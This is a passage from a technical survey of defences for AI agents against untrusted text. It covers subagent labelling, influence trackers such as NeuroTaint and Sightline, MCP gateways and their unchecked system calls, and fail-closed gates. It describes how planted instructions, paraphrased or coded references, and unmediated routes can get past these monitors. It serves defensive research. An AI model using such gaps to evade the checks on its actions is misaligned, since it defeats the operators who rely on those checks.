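A subagent also has to inherit the main agent's label, as it does in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026). If it started with a clean label, a main agent that had read private data could pass the data to a subagent with permission to publish it.

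APPA gives the main agent three ways to finish with a subagent. It can abandon the subagent, which leaves the main agent's label unchanged. It can accept an ordinary report and the restrictions that come with it. Or it can ask for an answer in a fixed format, which it must choose before the subagent reads anything untrusted. For a public bug report, the format might be a ticket number, a severity and the affected component, with no free text.

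An attacker can still influence which permitted answer comes back, as with FIDES's yes-or-no answers. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore treat the answer as untrusted unless the developer has declared in advance that the main agent may rely on that kind of answer. The upgrade notes don't suit a fixed format, just as they didn't suit CaMeL's fixed plan.

Where a fixed format works, subagents can keep untrusted text out of the main context. On 20 simulated office workflows, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna with APPA completed 88% of its runs, compared with 56.5% when it couldn't start isolated subagents. No attack succeeded in either version. However, abandoning a subagent doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

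### What each approach protects

The third column below assumes that the main agent obeys FIDES's policies after it reads the report, and that nothing restricts the subagent itself.

| What goes wrong | Claude Code in auto mode | DelegateGuard | Label carried back with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report repeats a planted instruction | May add a warning; the classifier checks most risky actions that follow | The main agent can act on it, but only within its own grant | The main agent can't take actions that require trust |
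| The subagent carries out a planted instruction | The classifier checks most risky actions first and reviews the history afterwards | Blocks data transfers and delegations outside the grant | No protection, because the action has already happened |
| The report contains a false statement | May add a warning | No protection | Marks the statement untrusted but doesn't correct it |
| The main agent is about to post private data in a public comment | The classifier may block the comment | Allows it if the grant covers the data and the destination | Blocks it if the report was private, and blocks harmless comments too |

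The proof about code review doesn't apply to Claude Code's classifier, because the classifier reads the comment. One of its default rules blocks sensitive details in public comments unless the user authorised them. But without the tool results, it may not recognise that an ordinary-looking comment describes the bug the owners wanted to keep secret.

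## NeuroTaint: tracking influence through the model itself

If a subagent's report carries the labels of everything the subagent read, even an honest report restricts the main agent. Any system that labels text by its source has this problem, because it can't easily determine which parts of the context a model used. NeuroTaint, a research system from April 2026, tries to determine this from the agent's log after the agent has acted. Sightline, from November 2026, estimates which parts the model used in each call, with an average error rate that the user chooses.

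### Influence without copying

Ordinary taint tracking follows data through a program's copies and calculations. If a program adds a tainted number to a clean one, the tracker marks the sum as tainted, because the code shows that the sum depends on both numbers. A language model has no such code to follow. It can paraphrase, summarise or translate a text, and the text can change its decisions even when the model repeats none of it.

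Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy a kettle for the office. The shop's catalogue, which the harness trusts, lists two suitable models, the Norfield and the Aldby. The agent would have picked the Norfield because it is cheaper, but a customer review says its handle broke after a week. The agent therefore orders the Aldby:

```
place_order(item="4471", quantity=1)
```

The review determined which kettle Ana gets, even though none of its words appear in the order. If someone who sells the Aldby wrote the review, a stranger has influenced her purchase.

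Influence also differs from justification. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' behaviour, notes that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. If a tracker finds that the review influenced the order, that doesn't show that the review is false or that the agent was wrong to believe it.

### Labelling everything, or only what mattered

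FIDES takes the cautious approach of applying its context label to everything the model writes. Costa and colleagues call this sound but possibly too conservative. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GIF* that it is hard to relax because any word in the context may slightly affect any later word, so a rule that forbids all influence forbids nearly everything.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary programs that insert values into a prompt and send it to a model. In calls based on code from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories, 12% to 14% of the inserted values made no visible difference to the output. The cautious label is therefore right about most single inputs, at least in programs like these, but one unnecessary "untrusted" label is enough to block a payment.

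The other response is to estimate which inputs mattered and drop the labels of the rest, but a wrong estimate can let untrusted input influence an action that is treated as trusted. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to make such mistakes safe. The system first produces an answer from the full context. It then removes the untrusted documents and measures whether the model still assigns that answer about the same probability. If so, it generates a new answer from the trusted documents alone and labels it trusted.

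In Ana's case, the order for the Aldby would probably look much less likely without the review, so the order would stay untrusted. If the system missed the review's influence, it would generate the order again without the review, and the new order would probably be for the Norfield. The reviewer's text couldn't have shaped that new order, even though the estimate was wrong.

On questions about news articles, this method found the more permissive label in 57% of the 647 cases where one was possible. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it dropped a label that the original answer needed. Regenerating the answer kept the system safe despite these mistakes, but the new answer could be worse. The method also needs extra model calls, and an attacker can stop it from relaxing a label by adding distracting text.

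*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines cautious tracking with estimation by a separate model to protect private records. The tracking selects every record that might have influenced an outgoing message, and the model compares those records with the message. Because the model also receives the records, it can look for paraphrases and coded references that a filter on the message alone would miss.

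### How NeuroTaint decides

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which is designed to find paths from a source to a sink. A source is a tool whose results an attacker might control, such as a web search. A sink is a tool whose use could affect security, such as sending an email or running code. NeuroTaint comes with a default list of both, and developers can add their own tools. If nobody lists the shell as a source, NeuroTaint presumably has no starting point for tracing a page downloaded with `curl`.

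NeuroTaint labels each piece of text from a source with the tool call that produced it, the time, and a confidence level for the link. Cai and colleagues call an influence explicit if some of the source's content appears in the sink call, even in different words. It is implicit if none of the content appears there, but replacing the source's text with something neutral would have changed or prevented the call.

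While the agent works, NeuroTaint builds a graph of tool calls and the labels that pass between them. For each sink call, it uses the graph to collect all the source text that could have reached that call. It then looks for explicit influence in four ways, starting with the cheapest:

1. It adds a unique random marker to the text a source returns. If the marker turns up in the sink call, the agent has copied from that text.
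2. It finds the longest sequence that the source and the sink call have in common, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A result of at least 0.15 normally counts as a match.
3. A small model converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the similarity between the lists is at least 0.60, NeuroTaint treats the sink call as a paraphrase.
4. It splits a long source into short pieces and compares each one with the sink call. One planted sentence barely affects the overall meaning of a long web page, so the third test could miss it.

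If all four find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for implicit influence. It gives a language model the agent's history with the source's text replaced by a neutral result, such as "No relevant information found", and asks whether the agent would still have made the same call. An answer of no counts as influence. According to the published prompt, the model predicts what the agent would have done, so NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent. The model also outputs a confidence rating, which Cai and colleagues warn against reading as a probability.

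NeuroTaint follows influence over time by saving each note's labels with the note and storing the whole graph when a session ends. In one of its test cases, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast and uses it in a report three days later. Retrieving the forecast restores its label but doesn't raise an alarm, since an agent may retrieve a note and then ignore it. NeuroTaint checks for influence only when the agent writes the report.

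### One order, checked three ways

The kettle order shows where the approaches differ. The last column assumes that NeuroTaint's test replaces one source at a time, as Cai and colleagues describe.

| What happened | Text matching | Cautious labelling | Estimating influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review made the agent switch to the Aldby | No influence, which is wrong | Untrusted, so the order needs approval | Influence, if the model predicts the agent's choice correctly |
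| A review praised the packaging, and the agent ordered the Norfield as it would have anyway | No influence | Untrusted, so the order needs approval | No influence |
| Reviews on two separate sites reported the broken handle, and the agent switched to the Aldby | No influence, which is wrong | Untrusted, so the order needs approval | Possibly no influence, because one review remains when the other is removed |

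Text matching gets the second case right only because it would give the same answer whatever the review contained. Cautious labelling never misses the influence, but it requires Ana to approve the order in all three cases. Estimating influence spares her one approval, but it may miss an attacker who posts the same complaint in two places.

Ana may also have wanted the agent to read reviews. In that case, the influence in the first row is part of the task, and somebody still has to decide whether to trust that particular review.

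### Results on TaintBench

Existing benchmarks mostly record whether an agent did something unsafe, so Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to test whether a detector can identify the text responsible. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text is meant to influence a sink. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and attempted each scenario five times. A scenario counted as flagged if the detector flagged at least three of the five runs. Besides NeuroTaint, the only system tested on TaintBench was a version of FIDES.

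| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrusted text influences the sink** | | | |
| Copied markers or wording | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Spread over fragments of a source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Carried between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Changes a decision without being copied | 40 | 37 | 17 |
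| Other cases | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| **No influence** | | | |
| Source and sink share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| The model could have known the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Source and sink both appear, with no connection | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Other clean scenarios | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the influences, and 92.1% of its flags were correct, compared with 54.0% and 50.5% for the FIDES version. The most interesting result is that it found 37 of the 40 cases of changed decisions, because no method based on matching words could find those cases.

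NeuroTaint would probably raise false alarms more often in real work than it did on TaintBench. It wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the sink call was about the same topic as the untrusted text but didn't depend on it. These make up only 7% of TaintBench's harmless scenarios, but they are probably much more common in practice, because an agent usually acts on the subject it has just read about. If half of an agent's harmless actions were of this kind, NeuroTaint might flag about half of its harmless actions.

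The test settings raise another doubt. Cai and colleagues say that the policies for "safe controls" required a similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these controls are the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the only scenarios where it could raise a false alarm. A real harness has no advance labels showing which actions are harmless, so it couldn't adjust the threshold this way.

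The comparison also says little about cautious labelling. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of influences found. Researchers often combine them in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and the FIDES version scored 0.522. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The FIDES version did worse than this, although cautious labelling should come close to flagging everything. The FIDES version raised no flags in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It also lost track of labels between sessions, whereas the FIDES design labels stored data. As with Louck's comparison of memory systems, the result seems to describe one adaptation of FIDES and not the design.

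On two older benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two systems scored almost the same. Neither benchmark tests whether a system can identify which text caused an action, so they can't show whether NeuroTaint does this better.

### Finding problems afterwards

NeuroTaint examines the log of a finished run, so it doesn't block anything. It can show Ana that a review probably influenced her order, but only after the shop has received the order. This makes it more useful for investigating incidents and testing agents before release than for stopping an attack. Checking took an average of 0.25 seconds per run, and each question to the model about implicit influence used an average of 457 tokens, so a company could probably check every run.

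Cai and colleagues also had other models review NeuroTaint's 203 flags and decide whether each action was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all 16 false alarms and confirmed 179 of the 187 real influences. The review was easier than it would be in practice, because the reviewing models were instructed to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data.

With stronger models running the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 52.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. TaintBench counts a scenario as an influence if the untrusted text was designed to reach the sink, even if the model ignores it. NeuroTaint may therefore be marked down for not finding an influence that never happened, so the lower recall doesn't necessarily mean it missed more real ones.

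### How Sightline reads a model call

NeuroTaint works from the log, whereas Sightline examines the model's internal calculations. For each value inserted into a prompt, NeuroTaint estimates whether the value "reaches" the output. A value reaches the output if the output repeats or transforms its content, or if the content determines a decision, a selection or the format. By this definition, the review reaches Ana's order. The definition comes from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), which sorts the ways a value can affect a model's output into 25 types.

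The method relies on attention, which lets a model use earlier text as it writes each new token. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions in the text. Xu and colleagues proved that if no later position attends to a value at all, small changes to that value can't affect the output.

That doesn't show which values matter, because models attend at least a little to everything in their input, including values they don't use. Xu and colleagues also proved that a value can receive almost no attention and still determine the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that a value was used. For the model Qwen3-8B, it takes 3,456 measurements per value and combines them into a score with a simple statistical model.

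Some competing methods measure how much the output changes when a value changes. GIF, for example, makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent part of a prompt and calculates how far the model's predictions would move. In a hiring example, an instruction planted in an applicant's CV had an estimated influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, while the employer's own criteria had 27. But the estimate shrinks when the model is nearly certain of its answer, as it may well be with an order number, because tiny changes then barely move its predictions.

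Removing a value and checking the result can fail when the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt, as it did in Ana's two matching reviews. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a value to a prompt. They measured how often each method ranked the value above an unrelated piece of text, where guessing would give 50%. The removal method's score fell from at least 92.9% to between 54.0% and 68.8%, depending on the model, while Sightline scored at least 99.0%.

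### What the calibration guarantees

Sightline drops a value's label if its score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the user chooses an acceptable miss rate α and collects labelled examples from *n* groups of related programs. Sightline draws one real influence at random from each group and sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position *k*, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

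and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 groups and a miss rate of 1%, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new program resembles the ones in the sample, a real influence drawn from it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores below the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 1,001, or just under 1%.

In tests on four small open models, Sightline set to a 1% miss rate removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels. The best competing method for each model removed 22.4% to 37.7%. If 13 of 100 inserted values didn't matter, Sightline would drop the labels of about six to nine of those 13, and about one label that it should have kept.

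The 1% is an average, so the rate can be worse for some kinds of calls. In a separate analysis with an overall miss rate of 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of the influences on the outputs that Qwen3-8B generated with the most certainty. Setting a separate threshold for each level of certainty largely fixes this, but removes slightly fewer unnecessary labels.

The guarantee also covers one call at a time. If a stranger's text passed through 20 calls in a row, each using only the previous call's output, and misses were independent, the chance of losing its label somewhere along the way would be

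1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The most important condition is that new calls come from the same population as the examples. Xu and colleagues found that the miss rate stayed near 1% when they set the threshold on one collection of programs and tested it on another. But an attacker who looks for wording that influences the model while getting a low score breaks the condition, and the 1% then no longer holds. Also, three language models labeled the examples and discussed their disagreements, so a miss means a disagreement with their verdict.

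Sightline can run before an agent acts. Reading a finished call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, and recording attention while Qwen3-8B wrote its answer added about 2% to the time. For models whose attention users can't access, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, Sightline can have a small open model read the same prompt and answer instead. This worked about as well as reading the original model, but in the test the same four small open models stood in for closed ones. Nobody has shown that it works as well for a much larger model.

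In a test on AgentDojo, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels from a Qwen3-8B agent's tool calls, with the target miss rate set at 5%. A policy like the one in FIDES then blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With so few calls, the true share that gets through could be as high as about 8%, and AgentDojo's attackers weren't trying to deceive Sightline.

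## Governed MCP: counting the paths a gateway covers

NeuroTaint follows influence only from tools listed as sources, and a filter catches only text on the routes connected to it. Both depend on a list of routes that may be incomplete. Governed MCP, a security gateway for agents, shows how hard it is to make a complete list. Its author first claimed that it checked every route, but withdrew the claim after counting again.

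### The protocol and the gateway

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs. The harness requests a list of tools from the server, then calls one by sending a standard message with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

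The server usually holds the passwords for the systems behind it, such as a company database. As *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains, the database can identify only the server, not which agent made a request or why. A check on the agent's behaviour therefore has to happen before the server acts.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) argues that the standard message makes this practical. Before MCP, each agent framework had its own way of calling tools. Now a single gateway can check every MCP call, whichever framework the agent uses. The gateway would be a chokepoint for actions, as a fetch filter is meant to be for web pages.

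But the protocol doesn't require the harness to consult a gateway. Many existing safety tools are libraries that run inside the agent's own process, where the agent's code can skip or change them. If a harness has a built-in shell, commands run in that shell aren't MCP calls.

Son therefore put the gateway in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, and wrote an experimental system called Anima OS to hold it. Agents run in a sandbox as WebAssembly, a portable code format. They can affect the rest of the computer only through host functions, a fixed set of functions that the kernel provides.

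The gateway checks each tool call's format, whether the agent may use the tool, and whether the agent is making too many calls. It also looks for known attack patterns in the arguments. A small language model then judges whether the call is dangerous, and the gateway applies twelve fixed rules.

### From 123 paths to 59

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, described a test program that listed 123 routes from an agent to the system. The paper reported that each route raised the gateway's counter exactly once, as expected if the gateway had checked every call.

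For the revised version, Son rebuilt the test and ran it inside Anima OS on 5 July 2026. This time it listed 59 routes, and the gateway checked 43 of them. Son withdrew the claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated".

| Kind of route | Listed | Checked | Read-only information | Touches nothing protected | Unchecked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
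| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The test recorded which mechanism, if any, checks each route. For each MCP tool, it also sent a trial call through all the gateway's checks without running the tool. It confirmed that the gateway refused a dangerous trial call.

Son considers ten of the 16 unchecked routes harmless. Five only return information about the system, and the other five don't reach anything the gateway protects. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop harmful actions, but the routes might still carry untrusted text. One of the read-only functions returns the list of MCP tools with their descriptions, which an agent reads. If the server belongs to another company, a stranger may have written those descriptions.

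The remaining six are system calls that reach protected resources without a check: `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Their names suggest they store and retrieve data and pass messages between programs. An agent inside the WebAssembly sandbox can't make system calls directly, so the gap presumably matters for programs that run outside the sandbox. Son plans to add the missing checks at a later milestone.

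The gateway checks 73% of the listed routes, or 88% excluding the ten harmless ones. Neither figure measures how well the gateway protects against attacks, because an attacker who could use one of the six remaining unchecked calls would have no reason to try the other routes.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as one path. Between the two versions, host functions rose from 15 to 18, yet the number of paths fell by more than half. Even the 18 host functions are hard to classify. Son's description of the code lists 16 as checked and two as read-only, while the test lists 15 as checked and three as read-only.

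Still, the corrected claim is much more useful than the original claim that everything is covered, because it names six calls that an operator can switch off or watch.

### Where the claim still holds

Son still claims complete mediation for the host functions and the MCP tools, meaning that none of their calls avoids the check. The best evidence is the structure of the code. The sandbox can't directly call the function that runs an MCP tool. An agent can reach that function only through a second one, which always runs the gateway check first. This argument also applies to calls that the test never made.

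Governed MCP assumes that the sandbox works. The software that turns WebAssembly into machine code has had bugs that could let a program escape, and Son doesn't try to rule out new ones.

The claim also applies only to calls in which the agent waits for the system to respond. Two agents can pass data through shared memory without the gateway inspecting it. When several tasks run at once, the target of a file path may change after the gateway approves the call but before the tool opens the path.

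### The same effect through another tool

A list of routes is more useful if it also records which routes can do the same thing. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give a precise version of this idea. Their system, SpecHarness, enforces written requirements on an agent's work. They call an action *a* closed if the following holds for every path π that is available to the agent:

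if π can produce the same effect as *a*, then the system either checks π as it would check *a*, or blocks π

By this definition, an action is open if the system leaves even one equivalent route unchecked. SpecHarness relies on advance checks only for actions that pass a closure audit. On other channels that it can safely isolate, it examines the result afterwards, and it rejects channels it doesn't support.

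Most agents can change a file in several ways, including with an editing tool, a shell command, a script or an MCP tool, and the checks on these can differ. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, an edit to a project file runs immediately if the agent uses the editing tool, but goes to the classifier if the agent uses a shell command.

Yu (2026) concludes in *Metis* that a gate must report which paths it covers. Metis is the part of a harness that decides on tool calls and runs them. It keeps built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools in one registry, so they all go through the same permission gate.

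Yu tested the gate on five routes: a built-in tool for writing files, the shell, an alias for a tool, an MCP tool, and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. For each route, Yu submitted one change that the gate should allow and one that it should refuse. The gate decided all ten cases correctly, but Yu checked only the decisions and never carried out the changes. The test shows that the gate was consistent across these routes in ten hand-picked cases. It doesn't show whether an agent could make a refused change some other way.

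In a second experiment, a subagent actually attempted a forbidden action. With a permission gate and a restricted list of tools, it couldn't carry out the action, and it saw none of five tools that offered a way around its limits. When Yu removed both protections, the action succeeded and all five tools appeared. Because Yu removed both protections at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

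Even within one system, "covered" can mean different things. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that places a proxy in front of an MCP server, so a call that Janus refuses never reaches the server. Developers can also build Janus into their own programs, but the action then runs inside the program, which could ignore a refusal and go ahead. For messages between agents, Janus checks the other agent's identity and records the messages but doesn't block any. An operator who counted all three as covered routes would overestimate the protection.

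### A bypass check for each type of action

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) attaches a condition about bypasses to every type of action. Its system, CXI, is a gate that checks, just before an action takes effect, whether each part of the action has authority from a source allowed to give it. It doesn't check whether a text is malicious.

Suppose an automated test fails and its log names the faulty file. CXI can take the file's path from the log once trusted code has confirmed that the path is valid. The log can't determine which tool the agent uses or mark a change as approved, even if it contains the word "approved".

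CXI applies this rule to protected fields, such as an email's recipient. Content that a tool will interpret, such as a shell command or a code change, needs authority for its exact effect. The call itself also needs permission, so that a stranger's text can't make the agent repeat a payment that was legitimate the first time. All these permissions must refer to the same action, and changing any detail afterwards invalidates them.

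The guarantee covers only actions that go through the gate. If an operator leaves a route outside it, Santos-Grueiro no longer claims any protection for that route. The paper therefore lists both what the gate checks and what has to be true of the ways around it:

| Type of action | What the gate checks | What must be true of other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The path, the operation and the effect of the new contents | Direct file functions and helper programs fail or go through the gate |
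| Shell | The command, its folder and settings, and its access to files, programs and the network | Command text taken directly from an untrusted source doesn't run |
| Network | The destination, the operation and whose authority the agent is using | Other client programs need the same permission |
| Code repository | The files, the starting version and the exact changes | A code change can't skip the check or apply to a different version |
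| Memory | Where the stored information came from and whether it is current | The agent can't use notes with missing or outdated labels |
| Other agents and bots | The recipient, the task and its permissions | Copied text becomes untrusted again when the next agent reads it |
| Packages and automated builds | The package's source, the build's privileges and any installation scripts | Installation scripts and builds need their own authority to change anything |

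The last row is easy to overlook. An operator might check the command that installs a package and forget that the package can run its own script during installation.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks in sandboxed repositories. The agent completed 231 of them safely, and no unauthorised action got through the gate. In 73 of the other runs the model's output was malformed, in 61 the proposed change had no authority for its effect, and in 35 an authorised action ran but the task still failed.

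The zero covers only violations at the gate. The test wouldn't have counted an action that went around the gate.

Writing the policies was also error-prone. They covered 149 fields across 24 tools and other endpoints, and a first audit found 18 problems. Some policies omitted content that could change a program's behaviour, and others accepted an approval written in ordinary prose. By the end of the audit, no remaining problem was serious enough to block use, but a developer who writes policies for a new system should probably expect similar mistakes.

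### Testing a real installation

The designer of a gate can specify what it does with the calls it receives, but only the operator can find out what else the agent can reach. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which sets out rules for approving high-risk actions, makes this distinction. Its rules require a valid permit for an action to go through an approved component, but they can't ensure that every component checks for one. For example, an agent might have its own password for an administration page and never need a permit.

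A claim about coverage should therefore specify which effects the gateway protects against, which components can produce them, where checks happen, and which failures the claim excludes. Son's revised paper comes close because it lists the six unchecked calls and limits its claim to two kinds of route.

*ZeroGate* (2026) recommends testing the installation. The operator uses the agent's real credentials to try to reach a protected service without going through the gate, then switches the gate off and checks whether any other process can still carry out the protected action. If either is possible, there is a bypass path. The tests should include retries, background processes and programs started from the shell, which are easy to forget.

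Many operators would prefer to start with a gate that records decisions without enforcing them. This can reveal missing connections and rules that would disrupt normal work. It can't show that the gate would have prevented anything, so *ZeroGate* advises operators to label record-only connections clearly and leave unprotected routes out of any coverage claim.

### Failing closed in practice

No operator will get every list right, so it matters how a gate handles something unfamiliar. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes a defence that fails closed throughout, designed for agents that run continuously and can access their owner's messages, files and scheduled jobs.

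The design has ten hooks, which are points where the harness runs extra code. Five record the source of information when it arrives, when the agent stores or retrieves it, and when the agent creates or loads an add-on. The other five check actions before they happen, covering tool calls, shell commands, file changes, scheduled jobs, and anything the agent sends over the network.

| What the gate lacks | What it does |
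|---|---|
| A recorded source for a piece of data | Treats the data as untrusted |
| A complete list of what influenced an action | Refuses the action |
| A rule for this kind of action, when the action would change something | Refuses the action |

If the gate can identify all the sources but some of them are untrusted, the owner can approve the action through a separate device that the model can't send messages to. The approval works once and only for that action.

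Microsoft's Agent Framework, by contrast, trusts the output of a tool the developer forgot to label. Under Maloyan and Namiot's rule, an agent that downloaded the wiki page through an unlabelled shell could no longer take consequential actions. The developer would probably notice the missing label fairly soon, because ordinary tasks would start to fail.

That is also the drawback, because one message from a stranger affects the rest of the session, as with FIDES's basic planner, and the owner would then have to approve nearly every consequential step. Maloyan and Namiot leave measuring this burden to later work.

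Maloyan and Namiot have also built only five of the ten hooks, around the agent's scheduler. In their tests, the gate allowed a scheduled job that was based only on the owner's request and refused one that drew on a note from an email. Another 13 tests check whether the source code lines behind their analysis have changed, to warn developers when the analysis may be out of date. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that these tests don't prove complete mediation.

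Failing closed can't help with an action that never reaches the gate. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling company AI systems, gives exactly one decision to every request in its standard format, but none to an operation that never becomes such a request. For this reason, Maloyan and Namiot require a sandbox around the whole agent, much like the one Flowsh puts around each command, to contain any add-on that acts without triggering a hook.

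A gate that fails closed can also stop agents from working. In Anima OS, if the language model that judges tool calls becomes unavailable, the gateway refuses every tool call from every agent. Checks are slow even when the model is available, taking about 0.36 seconds in tests outside Anima OS and 2.6 seconds inside it with longer prompts. Agents that share the model also have to wait their turn.

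Operators may therefore want a way around the gate for emergencies. *ZeroGate* accepts this if the emergency route has its own authorisation, a limited scope and a record of each use. It warns against software that quietly skips the gate when retrying a failed call. Metis has a different, deliberate exception. If a user has chosen to bypass permission prompts and the optional classifier crashes, a call that has passed the fixed checks still goes ahead. Yu documents this, so users can at least take it into account.

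### What a list of paths can't show

A test that works through a list of routes can find a missing check only on a route in that list. Son's first test reported success on all 123 of its paths. The second found gaps because it included system calls and compared each one with the mechanism that was supposed to check it. It would still miss a route its author hadn't thought of, such as a new way for two programs to share data.

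Limiting what an agent can reach defends against such routes better than making the list longer. If the sandbox allows only 18 functions, an overlooked function outside those 18 can't do any harm unless the sandbox itself fails. A coding agent with an open shell has no comparable limit, because any program on the computer might offer another route.

Complete coverage also doesn't show whether the gateway makes good decisions. In Son's test, all 101 tool calls went through the gateway, and 37 of them were dangerous. The gateway blocked 30 of the dangerous calls but let seven through, and it wrongly blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones. In one of the calls it missed, a shell command hid every file in a website's folder by renaming it. The model classified this as ordinary file management.

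The gateway relied mostly on its language model to stop dangerous calls. Without the model, it still checked every call but stopped only ten of the 37 dangerous ones. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small one from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. Son wrote and labelled the test calls, so the results may not apply to other people's agents.

The gateway also checks only the request that an agent sends to an MCP tool, and doesn't yet scan the result that comes back. If an agent uses an MCP tool to read the wiki page, the gateway rightly allows the harmless request. The upgrade notes then reach the model unchecked, along with any instruction that a stranger has added to them. This route is still counted in the test as one of the 43 that the gateway covers. Son calls injections in tool results the strongest class of attack still open, and plans to scan results in a later version.
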